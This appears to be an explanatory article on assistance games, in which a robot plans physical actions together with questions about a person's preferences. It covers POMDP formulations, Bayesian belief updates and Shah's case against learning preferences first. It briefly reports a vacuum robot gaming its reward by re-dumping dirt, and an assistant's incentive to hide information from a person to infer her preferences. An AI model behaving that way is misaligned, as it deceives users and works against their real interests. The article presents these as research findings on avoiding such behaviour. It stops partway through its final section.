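# Planning that combines physical actions with questions about a person's preferences

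## What does it mean to plan actions and questions together?

People give household robots and software assistants short instructions that leave out much of what they want. One way to handle this is to plan physical actions and questions together. The machine makes a single plan in which some steps change the world and others ask the person something, and the steps after a question depend on the answer. Researchers have worked on versions of this problem since the mid-2000s. The early assistants guessed a person's goal by watching them. Many recent ones use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a request and write their own questions.

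A robot is told to "clear the table" after dinner. It sees dirty plates, used napkins, half a loaf of bread and a bowl with some soup left in it. Hardly anyone wants dirty plates left on the table, so the robot stacks them and carries them off at once. Some people keep leftover bread and soup for the next day and others throw them out, so when the robot reaches them, it asks what to do and acts on the answer. In *Details Make a Difference*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a test around this case, with 40 table scenes and 184 objects. When the instruction is only to clear the table, the correct behaviour in their test is to ask about the leftovers and sort everything else by common sense.

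### Guess, ask first, or mix

The robot could guess, which takes none of the person's attention. Guessing is clearly right for the plates but risky for the leftovers, where the harm depends on which mistake the robot makes. If it wrongly puts bread in the fridge, it can still throw the bread out tomorrow, but it can't recover soup that it has poured away. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, suggests more generally that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the agent can reverse it, but that the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't.

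A robot could also ask all its questions before it touches anything. The system that Sun and colleagues describe goes through its list of objects, asks about each one whose destination is uncertain, and sends commands to the arm only when the list is complete. This does little harm with two leftovers on the table, but it gets tedious when the questions cover a whole household's habits. In the simulated kitchen of *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), users have 14.25 preferences each on average, of which only 5.5 apply to a given task. The agent also starts each task without knowing which movable objects are in the house, so it could ask which milk someone likes when the fridge holds only one carton. An agent that settled every preference in advance would ask many questions whose answers it never used. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that a stream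 of questions and requests overloads the person receiving them.

The remaining option is to mix actions and questions. The robot loads the plates before it knows what the person wants done with the leftovers, and asks questions as they come up. *ADAPT* lets its agents do this. At every step, the agent picks a physical action, a question for the user or a command to stop. This makes mixing possible, but an agent can make each choice without planning ahead.

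### Why the plan has to branch

A plan without questions can often be a list, such as putting the plates in the dishwasher, the napkins in the bin and the bread in the fridge. When a plan includes a question, the right next step depends on a reply the robot does not have yet, but the robot can work out in advance what to do for each possible reply. If it asks about the leftovers and the person says "keep them", it finds a box, fills it and puts it in the fridge. If the person says "throw them out", it empties the bowl and puts that in the dishwasher too. "Keep the bread but not the soup" requires a third course of action. The plan is therefore a tree, and the robot follows one path through it. Three yes-or-no questions in a row allow eight different sequences of answers, and ten allow 1,024. This growth is a large part of why these plans are hard to compute.

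Considering the possible answers to a question can change what the robot does before it asks. Suppose the only box with a lid is dirty, and a dishwasher cycle takes two hours. A robot that considers only the dishes puts the box in with the plates and starts the machine. Ten minutes later, the person tells it to keep the leftovers, and it has no clean box to put them in. A robot that plans for the answer rinses the box by hand first. It doesn't yet know what the person wants, and it will have wasted a minute if the answer is "throw them out", but it rinses the box because "keep them" is also a likely answer and the box would then be useful.

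Two kinds of agent would handle the box differently. A *replanning agent* updates its view of the person after each answer, but makes each new plan as if it would learn nothing more. It uses a separate rule to decide when to ask, such as "ask whenever a destination is unclear". An *integrated planner* uses one policy to choose both actions and questions, and takes future answers into account when it chooses the present step. Both might clear the plates, ask about the bread and act on the reply, so someone watching could not tell them apart until the box came up. A *two-phase agent* asks all its questions first, and finishes learning what the person wants before it starts to act on it.

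Branching also shows when a question is pointless. If every branch leads to the same action, the robot can act without asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) turns this into an exact rule for LLM agents. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have, and ask if each possible preference could be satisfied but no single action suits them all. In one of the paper's examples, a group choosing an apartment hasn't settled one comparison between preferences. The agent need not ask about it if the same apartment comes out best either way. Similarly, a robot at the dinner table need not ask what to do with mouldy bread, since both thrifty and wasteful people would throw it away.

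### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as where each plate is, how much soup is left, and whether the dishwasher is running. An *action* is anything the agent can do at a given step. A *physical action*, such as moving a bowl, changes the world. For a software agent, editing a file counts as a physical action. A *query* asks the person something to learn what they want. It changes only the information the robot has, but it slightly interrupts the person.

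A *reward function* is a rule that scores states and actions by how good they are for the person. One diner's rule might give ten points for bread in the fridge and take away ten for bread in the bin. Another's might do the reverse. Both might also give points for clean plates and take away one for each interruption. Asking about the bread would then score better on average than guessing, unless the robot is already nearly sure of the answer. Designers who try to write the whole rule themselves often get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot scores highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

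So the robot has to find out what the reward function is. The *preference parameter*, written θ (the Greek letter theta), determines which reward function the person has. At the table, θ might take just two values, "keeps leftovers" and "discards leftovers", and in a richer model it could be a long list of numbers. The camera shows the bread but not θ, so θ is a *hidden state*, a part of the situation that affects how good each action is but that the agent cannot observe directly. The standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

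The robot doesn't know θ, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of θ. It uses *Bayes' rule* to revise the belief when it observes something. Suppose that out of 100 people like this diner, 50 keep leftovers and 50 discard them, and that 40 of the keepers and 10 of the discarders would wrap half a cake and put it in the fridge. If the robot sees her do this, its belief that she keeps leftovers rises from 50% to 80%, because 40 of the 50 people who would do it are keepers. In general, the rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by how probable the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The robot updates on spoken answers in the same way, and a mumbled reply should change its belief less than a clear one.

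Possible preferences can be written as ordinary sentences instead of numbers or labels. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes out several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The system uses these scores in place of the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, which cannot be computed exactly when the possibilities are open-ended.

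A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation, given what it has observed. The branching plan for the table is a policy in the form of a tree. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that an assistant's policy has to depend on the whole history of what it has seen, because any part of that history may be evidence about the person's goal. A rule based only on the current state of the table would ignore the cake. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in their model, the robot can act optimally without storing every detail of that history, using only the current state and its belief.

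### Preferences, facts and requests for help

Robots ask people about facts as well as preferences. A robot might ask whether the dishes in the machine are clean, for example, though it could open the door and look. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, show what goes wrong when an agent confuses the two. A traveller asks an airline's software agent for a later flight. Only she can say what she means by "later", but the agent can find her ticket number and the available flights in the airline's records. One agent asks her what "later" means but also asks for the ticket number. Another looks up everything, never asks what "later" means and books the wrong flight.

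The same work reports how often each kind of gap arises. In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, 89.1% of the missing information concerned the world and 10.9% concerned the user. That proportion probably depends heavily on the setting, since most of what a customer-service agent lacks is in a database. A robot making someone's breakfast may well face a different mix. Still, an agent that asks the user about every uncertainty will often be asking for information it should get elsewhere.

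A robot asks about preferences to get information, and may then do all the physical work itself, whereas it asks for help when it needs a person to act. For example, it may know exactly what the person wants but need someone to lift a soup pot that is too heavy for its arm. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a robot that negotiates with a person over who does which step of a household task. It weighs how likely it is to manage the step itself, how much effort the step would require from the person and how likely the person is to agree. One line of work, which *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes, words requests for help in the way most likely to get the listener to do the right thing.

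Dialogue collected for other purposes may contain little about preferences. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations in which one partner gives instructions and the other carries them out. Only 1.6% of the utterances asked for additional information, and another 2.7% gave information relevant to hidden preferences.

The wording of a question does not always show whether it is about a fact or a preference. "Where do the bowls go?" is a factual question if the robot wants to know which cupboard the household uses, and a preference question if the family has just moved in and has not decided. As a rough test, a question is about a fact if the robot could find the answer without the person, by looking or by consulting a record. Some obstacles remain whatever the person prefers. If the fridge is full and the instruction was to keep all the food cold, learning that she likes the soup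 better than the bread does not help. Li, Lin and colleagues treat such cases separately and say the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. In the narrow version of the planning problem, the robot weighs questions about what the person wants against physical actions it could take now.

### Origins

The idea of treating a person's goal as hidden state goes back to 2007 work by Fern and colleagues on "decision-theoretic assistance". Their assistant watches someone work, keeps a belief about the goal and picks the actions that should save the most effort. In an early version of the study, twelve people fetched items in a simple computer game while the assistant opened doors for them, which cut their effort to less than half of what the best unassisted route required. The assistant asked no questions. Fern and colleagues mentioned questions as a possible extension,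 but expected that in many settings a person's actions would reveal the goal quickly enough. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who knows θ and may deliberately teach the robot. They named the model *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*; in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches the person and infers a reward function from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the model was meant as the simplest case of an *assistance game*, a cooperative game in which person and agent share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), an attempt to solve such games at scale, traces the approach to these two groups and to Shah and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that a robot should learn what the person wants and decide what to do within one policy, so that its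 plans can depend on answers it has not yet received.

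## Why can't a robot learn the preferences first and act afterwards?

Having one part of a system learn what a person wants and another part do it looks like good engineering, because engineers can build and test each part separately. Many systems work this way. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to learn a model of the reward function from expert demonstrations or from people's choices between behaviours, then train an agent by trial and error to score well on that model. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an ambitious version that once circulated as a plan for making advanced AI safe. The plan was to infer a reward function that represents human values from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

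*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, argues against separating learning from acting. They call the two-part design "reward learning" and the design in which a single policy does both "assistance". Shah told the podcast TalkRL that they wanted to explain why the earlier models by Fern's and Hadfield-Menell's groups were so attractive.

### A pie for Alice

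Alice wants her robot to bake a pie, but she is at the office and the robot can't talk to her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and any guess will probably be wrong. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot makes that first, then asks Alice which filling she wants when she comes home.

A two-phase agent given the same job can ask questions and wait for answers only in its learning phase, and can bake only in its acting phase. Alice can't answer until she gets home. If the learning phase ends before then, the robot makes the crust without knowing which of the three fillings she wants. It can no longer ask, so it has to guess, and if the fillings are equally likely, it is right one time in three. If the learning phase lasts until Alice is home, the robot gets its answer, but it has stood idle all afternoon and she has to wait while it makes the crust.

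A robot that learns the preferences first and acts afterwards makes every query before its first physical action. The good plan needs a physical action, then a query, then another physical action, so moving the boundary between the two phases doesn't help. A faster computer or a better model of Alice would not help either, because the robot cannot make a query once it is acting.

### Reward learning as a restricted kind of assistance

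Shah and colleagues also prove that reward learning is equivalent to assistance with two restrictions added. They call the restricted version *two-phase communicative assistance*.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which builds on their work, defines "communicative" to mean that the person's actions have no effect on how the world changes. Alice can tell the robot things, but she can't fetch the flour or start on the crust herself.

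In a two-phase approach, the robot can't ask questions after it starts acting or do anything useful while it waits for an answer.

With both restrictions in place, the robot collects what Alice tells it, forms a belief about θ, and then acts to maximize expected reward under that belief, with nothing more to learn. Shah defines reward learning this way: one system estimates the reward function and passes the estimate to another system that acts on it. An integrated planner can follow any two-phase plan, asking everything first whenever that is best. An ideal integrated planner can therefore never do worse than an ideal two-phase agent on the same problem, as long as both have the right model of the person.

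A two-phase agent can still take uncertainty into account. Shah points out that its learning phase can pass on a probability distribution over preferences, and its acting phase can then be cautious and plan for bad cases. But caution can achieve less than asking one more question, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A robot makes office supplies for someone who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that when the learning phase ends, the robot thinks it equally likely that she wants only paperclips (θ = 1) or only staples (θ = 0). Making 90 of either item is worth 90 or nothing, so 45 on average, while making 50 of each is worth 50 in both cases. The robot therefore makes 50 of each, although a single answer from her at that point would have let it make 90 of the item she wants, worth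 90.

### What a single policy gains

Shah names three benefits of assistance. The most basic, which the pie illustrates, is that the robot can make plans that depend on feedback it has not yet received. Making the crust at noon is worthwhile because the robot expects to know the filling by evening. The same expectation gives it a reason to leave the crust empty until then, since apples would be hard to remove. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as preserving option value, meaning that assistive agents try to avoid steps that would rule out choices they may want later.

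A robot that plans its actions and questions together also asks only about things that matter for what it is likely to do. Shah imagines a household robot that has just been switched on and wants to learn θ. It starts with a reasonable question, asking Alice what time she likes to eat. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. Each answer tells the robot something about her reward function. A person wouldn't ask about the aliens because the situation will probably never come up. In the split design, only the part that plans actions makes such predictions, so the part that asks questions can't use them to decide what to ask.

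A two-phase agent can get part of this benefit, because it can choose its questions too. Shah says that *active learning*, in which the robot picks its own questions, works in both designs. A designer could also give the learning part a forecast of which situations are likely, so that it would skip questions about aliens. But the two-phase agent can't put a question off until it knows whether it needs the answer. Suppose that twenty small things could go wrong with the pie, such as a torn crust or a shortage of sugar, each with a one in ten chance, and that Alice has a view on how to handle each. The two-phase agent must ask twenty questions before it starts or manage without some of the answers. An integrated planner can ask as problems arise, which means two questions on an average day. If it expects Alice to be out of reach when the crust might tear, it can ask about the crust in the morning.

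*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) extends the point to a person's biases. An assistant that learns while it helps can reduce its uncertainty about her biases and reward function where they affect its decisions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also subtract from the reward a penalty for the user's effort in reading questions and writing replies.

The remaining benefit is that the robot can learn from what the person is already doing, without asking questions, and use what it learns straight away. In Shah's example, a robot starts its day in the kitchen by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which the person obviously wants. When the person starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner treats the demonstration and its own work as separate episodes, so it would watch someone make a whole cake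 from scratch on one occasion and help on the next. The assistive robot learns and helps within the same episode, provided it understands enough about kitchens and people's usual preferences to act with some confidence.

A robot may have useful evidence about a person's preferences before it has seen the person do anything. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, starts from the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A vase still standing on a table suggests that somebody wants it unbroken. A robot that simply maximised the reward function inferred from the room would be strongly biased towards leaving everything as it was. Shah therefore treats the inference as a starting belief, which the robot revises as it interacts with the person.

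Ordinary behaviour can also mislead the robot. In the office supplies example, suppose that the person makes two items before the robot starts, and that her θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips slightly more than staples. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is acting for herself concludes that θ is above 0.5. If it began by treating all values as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. Had she made one of each, the robot would have put θ at 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. That choice would have lost her 0.04 at first but gained her 3.2 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that doing the task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach a robot that is watching. A person who doesn't know this, or is busy, will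 give the robot a wrong impression, which it could correct by asking a question.

### Why not learn again during the task?

Shah and colleagues argue that alternating between learning and acting, for example ten steps of each at a time, doesn't work either. They heard this suggestion so often that they included it in their analysis and named it *interactive reward learning*. An agent built this way is a replanning agent, because the part that acts always plans as if the current belief were final.

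The reply is better than Shah's verdict suggests, because it lets the robot ask a question after it has started acting. The robot can make the crust, return to learning when Alice walks in, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. In the original story, this agent behaves the same way as an integrated planner. A replanning agent that has settled on apple for now will start with a crust, since an apple pie needs one, and the crust happens to suit the other two pies.

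Small changes to the story remove the luck. Suppose that Alice likes only one of the three pies, and that a pie she dislikes is worse than no pie because it wastes the fruit. At noon the replanning agent gives each filling a one in three chance and assumes it will never learn more. Every pie then seems worse than no pie, so it makes nothing. It starts the crust only at six, when Alice comes home and says "cherry". An integrated planner would have made the crust at noon, because it would have expected her to say which pie she likes.

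Or suppose that the apples are fresh, the cherries and blueberries are in the freezer and need hours to thaw, and apple is slightly more likely than either of the others. The replanning agent plans an apple pie and leaves the other fruit in the freezer. It asks Alice as soon as she arrives. She says "cherry", but the cherries are still frozen. An integrated planner would have taken out the cherries and the blueberries at noon. No plan for a single known pie includes thawing both, so an agent that plans only for the pie it currently expects to bake can't prepare for her other possible answers.

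A designer can patch these failures with extra rules, such as "start on any step that several plans share" or "thaw everything that might be needed". These rules often work, but the designer, not the robot, has to look ahead, and the robot will fail in the first case the designer missed.

Preparation matters even when the robot can't control when it learns the preferences. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) both study a *delayed specification assistance game*, in which the person tells the agent the complete reward function at some later time and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. The agent has no questions to choose, and once it knows the reward function it can follow the best policy for it, so the only difficult decisions are the ones it makes while waiting. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking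 by Artificial Intelligence*, the solution trades off the reward the agent expects under its present uncertainty against its ability to do well later under a range of possible reward functions. A replanning agent would consider only the expected reward, because it does not expect to find out which function is the real one.

How much the robot loses by planning its questions and actions separately depends on the task. A replanning agent with a sensible rule for asking will do nearly as well as an integrated planner, with far less computation, if Alice is always within earshot, preparation takes no time, and the robot can undo its mistakes. The integrated planner's advantage grows when answers come late, preparations are slow, or early steps use something up. Much household work is like this, since food has to thaw and washing machines take an hour.

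### Ideal agents and real ones

Shah acknowledged in an interview that the paper defines a mathematical problem and discusses agents that are optimal for it, without considering how to build such an agent in practice. The guarantee that an integrated planner does at least as well as a two-phase agent therefore holds only for ideal versions of both. A poor approximation to the integrated planner might easily do worse than a well-made two-phase agent.

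Approximations are unavoidable because the ideal agent requires a great deal of computation. It has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and revise them all each time she does something. Rewriting the game as a POMDP doesn't remove this difficulty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers had only demonstrated assistive agents in toy gridworlds, which are small simulated maps made of squares. Three years later, *AssistanceZero* still described the earlier work as limited to simple settings.

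Shah also distinguishes between how developers train a system and what it does once it is running, and the argument for assistance is about the second. The argument is easy to misread as an attack on the common practice of training AI on human feedback, because "reward learning" sounds like a name for that practice. Shah says that developers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an integrated planner or one that behaves like a two-phase agent. In related work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 to copy people who ask for clarification before they answer.

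Shah has written elsewhere that assistance games are best thought of in relation to deployment, not training. The framework assumes a person whom the assistant can watch and question. That person is present when the assistant is in use but not during most of its training, and Shah finds it less clear how the framework applies to that stage. This leaves a gap for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Developers can reward a system for asking Alice about the filling at the right moment, but several internal procedures could produce the same question. One system might ask because it has worked out what it would do with each answer. Another might ask because questions usually followed vague requests in its training data, and it would leave the cherries in the freezer.

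## How is the problem written as mathematics?

To compute a plan for Alice's kitchen, a designer has to write down what Alice and the robot can each do, what the robot can observe and how good every outcome would be. An assistance game puts all this into a *tuple*, an ordered list of mathematical objects. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 has eight of them:

M = ⟨S, Aᴴ, Aᴿ, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

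The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot, and the R that stands alone is the reward function.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Alice's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | crust made or not, fruit frozen or thawed, Alice in or out |
| Aᴴ | what the person can do | answer, fetch flour, nothing |
| Aᴿ | what the robot can do | make the crust, ask about the filling, wait |
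| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | rolling out the dough usually produces a crust |
| Θ | the possible values of θ | apple, blueberry, cherry |
| R | the reward for each state and pair of actions, given θ | 10 points for the pie she likes |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and each θ | one in three for each filling |
| γ | the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay | 1, if the delay itself costs nothing |

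A game starts with a random draw from P₀, which settles the first state and Alice's θ. Alice sees her θ and the robot doesn't, but both know P₀. At each step both see the state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. Alice's policy πᴴ can depend on θ. The robot's policy πᴿ can depend only on the states and actions it has seen so far. Together the two policies earn

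J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where R₁ is the reward at the first step and E is the average over everything uncertain, including θ.

θ can be much richer than a choice of filling. In a coding task, *AssistanceZero* suggests, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In the experiments there, θ is the complete plan of a house in the building game Minecraft, and it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

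### Actions, questions and costs

The definition treats rolling out dough and asking a question alike, as members of Aᴿ. To plan with both, it helps to split the set:

Aᴿ = Act ∪ Ask

Act holds the physical actions, including waiting, and Ask holds the queries. The reward splits as well:

R(s, a; θ) = r(s, a; θ) − c(s, a)

Here r is the task reward, which depends on what Alice wants, and c is the cost of the action. For a physical action, c covers effort and materials. For a query, it covers the interruption and can vary with the state, so c can be higher during a meeting than at the kitchen table. Because r and c are in the same units, the designer has to choose how much task reward an interruption is worth, and the formulation doesn't determine that value. If people differ in how much they mind questions, the designer can make c depend on θ too, but the robot then also has to learn how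 much each person minds.

The game must also represent the person's answers. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) does this by pairing each ordinary human action with a message. The assistant observes the message, which has no other effect on the world. Without this message, if the person picks whatever gives her the best immediate result, the assistant's best policy may be to hide some information from her. Hiding it works as a query, because the choice she makes without it reveals her preferences. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears when she can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

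Emmons and colleagues also let each player see only part of the world, so Alice might not know what is in the freezer. The pie example requires just the simpler version, in which θ is the only thing the robot can't see.

### From a game to a POMDP

In a game, the best policy for each player depends on the other's policy. A designer can remove this mutual dependence by assuming a particular πᴴ, for example that Alice tells the truth whenever she is home to answer. The robot can then treat Alice as part of its environment, like the oven. The oven heats up with some probability when the robot switches it on, and Alice says "cherry" with some probability when the robot asks and she wants cherry. Only the robot still has decisions to make, so the problem is a POMDP, which has one decision-maker and some hidden information. *AssistanceZero* credits this result to Shah and colleagues and calls this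 kind of problem an *assistance POMDP*.

The state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ), of which the robot sees only s. The probability of a new s is its probability under T, averaged over everything Alice might do and weighted by how likely she is to do it under πᴴ. θ never changes. After each action the robot receives an observation o, made up of the new s and whatever Alice has just done or said. If the robot and Alice move at the same time, she can't answer a question in the step in which the robot asks it, so the state also has to record the question until she answers.

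A solution to this POMDP is a robot policy that maximizes expected reward if Alice behaves as the designer assumed. Such a policy is called a *best response* to πᴴ.

### The belief update and the Bellman equation

After each observation the robot revises its belief b by Bayes' rule, as it did when the diner wrapped her cake:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(o | s, a, θ) ÷ P(o | s, a, b)

The vertical bar means "given". P(o | s, a, θ) is the *response model*, the probability of seeing o after action a if the person's preference is θ. The divisor, which rescales the result, is the average of that probability over the current belief. If an observation is equally likely under every θ, its probability equals the divisor, so the two cancel and the belief stays the same. For example, making a crust doesn't change the belief, because dough turns into a crust whichever pie Alice likes.

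The robot can plan from s and b alone, and the best it can expect from there is V(s, b), which satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(o | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ]

The first sum, over θ, is the average reward for taking action a now. The second sum, over every observation that might follow, weights the value of the resulting state and belief by how likely that observation is. Future answers affect this value through the updated belief, b′.

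In the pie example, b′ can change what the robot does at noon. Suppose the pie Alice likes is worth 10 points at seven o'clock and 6 at eight, and a pie she dislikes is worth −8. The robot loses 1 point for making the crust and 0.5 for asking. It can't reach her before six, each filling has a one in three chance of being the one she likes, and γ is 1. If the robot makes the crust at noon and asks at six, b′ puts all the probability on one filling whichever answer it gets. The robot then serves the right pie at seven, for a total of 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5. If it waits until six to start, it serves the right pie at eight, for a total of 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5.

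If b′ never differed from b, the robot would have to choose a filling without knowing which one the person prefers. Any pie would be worth (10 − 8 − 8) ÷ 3 = −2 on average, so the robot would do better to bake nothing, and making the crust would waste a point. The crust is worth making only because V depends on s′ and b′ together. Making the crust changes the state and the answer changes the belief, and the robot needs both changes to bake a good pie on time. A replanning agent in effect solves the equation with b in place of b′, so it waits until six and ends up with 4.5 points instead of 8.5.

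Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the belief has stopped changing, the robot's best plan is to act as if θ were equal to its average under the belief. In their office supplies example, suppose that the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that started with all values equally likely and saw her make two staples should then act exactly as if θ were one sixth. This calculation is much easier than solving the full Bellman equation, and it is correct for a robot that will get no more information, but a replanning agent uses it too early, while it can still learn more about θ.

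### Absence, delay and error

The same equations can cover a person who can't be reached. The state includes whether Alice is home, and T gives the probability that she comes back at each step. While she is out, the response model gives "no reply" a probability of one under every θ. Asking a question would leave the belief unchanged and still lower the reward by 0.5, so the best policy includes no questions while she is out. It can include actions that prepare for her return, because the Bellman equation includes the value of later states in which she can answer.

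For late answers, the state has to remember which questions are outstanding, and the robot can work while it waits. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* solves a simple case, in which the person has the same chance p at every step of revealing the whole reward function. Until then, the robot's best plan is the plan for an ordinary decision problem with nothing hidden and this reward:

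R′(s) = (1 − p) · [average reward in s] + p · [average value of s to a robot that knows θ]

The discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ. When p is zero, only the average reward remains, which is all a replanning agent considers when it plans. As p rises, the second term gets more weight. The paper compares a robot in this position to a taxi driver without a passenger, who does best to wait near many likely customers.

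In that model, the timing of the answer does not depend on θ, so the robot learns nothing from silence. In other settings, the robot can learn about θ from silence. For example, if Alice would have texted straight away to veto blueberries, an hour without a text makes blueberry more likely.

Only the response model has to change to allow for mistaken answers. Suppose that over a bad phone line the robot hears the right filling 80% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10% of the time. When it hears "cherry", the probability it assigns to cherry rises from one third to 80%, and the expected value of a cherry pie at seven is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 points. If it asks again and hears "cherry" again, the probability rises to 97%, as long as errors in the two answers are independent. If the errors come from her accent, they are not independent, so the second answer adds much less information,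 and a robot that treats it as independent will be too confident.

### The person as environment or as player

Fern and colleagues defined an earlier version of the model, the *hidden-goal Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of goals G where the assistance game has Θ, and its tuple includes the person's policy, which need not be good. Each goal gives the assistant an ordinary decision problem, and all these problems have the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which. The person and the assistant take turns. The basic set-up doesn't include direct questions, but the transition probabilities may depend on the goal, so a modeller can represent a reply as a state change that differs between goals.

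The 2006 version by Fern and colleagues, the assistant POMDP, minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The assistant can take any number of actions before it takes a "noop", which leaves the world unchanged and lets the person act. The cost of a noop is the expected cost of the person's next action. If the robot stands by while Alice rolls out the dough, her effort therefore adds to the total it is trying to minimise.

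The designer rarely knows the person's policy in advance, so Fern and colleagues start by assuming that people are close to optimal. They model this with a *Boltzmann distribution*, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value for the person's goal. The assistant then corrects this initial model as it observes what the person does.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person is a player too, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the pair of policies that together earn the most reward. They also turn their problem into a POMDP, but in a different way, by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At every step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule that lists what to do for each value of θ. Alice applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator, who knows the rule, works out from her action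 what θ might be. The coordinator is the only decision-maker and θ is the only hidden quantity, so this is a POMDP, and its number of states is the number of world states times the number of values of θ. For cooperative games in general, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations, which makes the number of states exponentially larger.

The number of possible rules makes the solution hard to compute. If Alice can do three things and θ has ten values, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this exponential growth makes all but trivial games hard to solve this way, and that the solutions are optimal only if the human acts optimally.

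Solving the assistance POMDP gives the best policy for a robot helping a person who behaves in a given way. Solving the coordinator's POMDP gives the best pair of policies for the robot and Alice together, which is useful only if Alice follows hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program her to do so.

When the person is a player, the same action can also carry different information depending on her policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that in an assistance game the change in belief depends on the whole policy, including what she would have done with other preferences. In the office supplies example, someone who considers only her own output makes one paperclip and one staple only if θ is exactly 0.5. In the solution Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, she also considers what the robot will learn, and makes one of each whenever θ is between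 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that sees one of each therefore needs to know which policy she is following before it can tell whether to conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 or only that it lies in that range.

A simulated navigation task tested the benefit of such teaching. A program in the human's role steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to find its own way from a random starting place. An "expert" program went straight to the best area and stayed there. A "teaching" program also visited the second-best area, so the robot learned about both. Across 500 reward functions, the robot did better on all three measures after the teaching program. No people took part, so the test shows that teaching would help this robot, but not that people would teach this way.

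*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that treating the person as a fixed source of observations is useful but can be wrong in ways that matter, because people may adapt to the robot and may give up some reward to inform it. It also finds that relying on them to do so is risky. When a person's actions serve purely as signals in a code, the team can learn as well as possible, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the person encodes them. This is a reason to prefer plain questions where the robot can ask them. "Which filling would you like?" is much less likely to be misread than a signal such as two paperclips, and a fixed response model is probably good enough for direct questions in many cases.

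### A robot that pays for being uncertain

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, used the same mathematics for a robot whose only job is to find out what someone wants to teach it. The robot was simulated on a screen with three balls. A teacher received a card with one of 24 possible tasks, each of which was to place a particular ball at one of four distances from another, and could communicate only by pressing the spacebar to show approval. The robot could light a ball, as if to ask "this one?", or pick it up and slide it around. It used these physical actions in its simulated world as queries.

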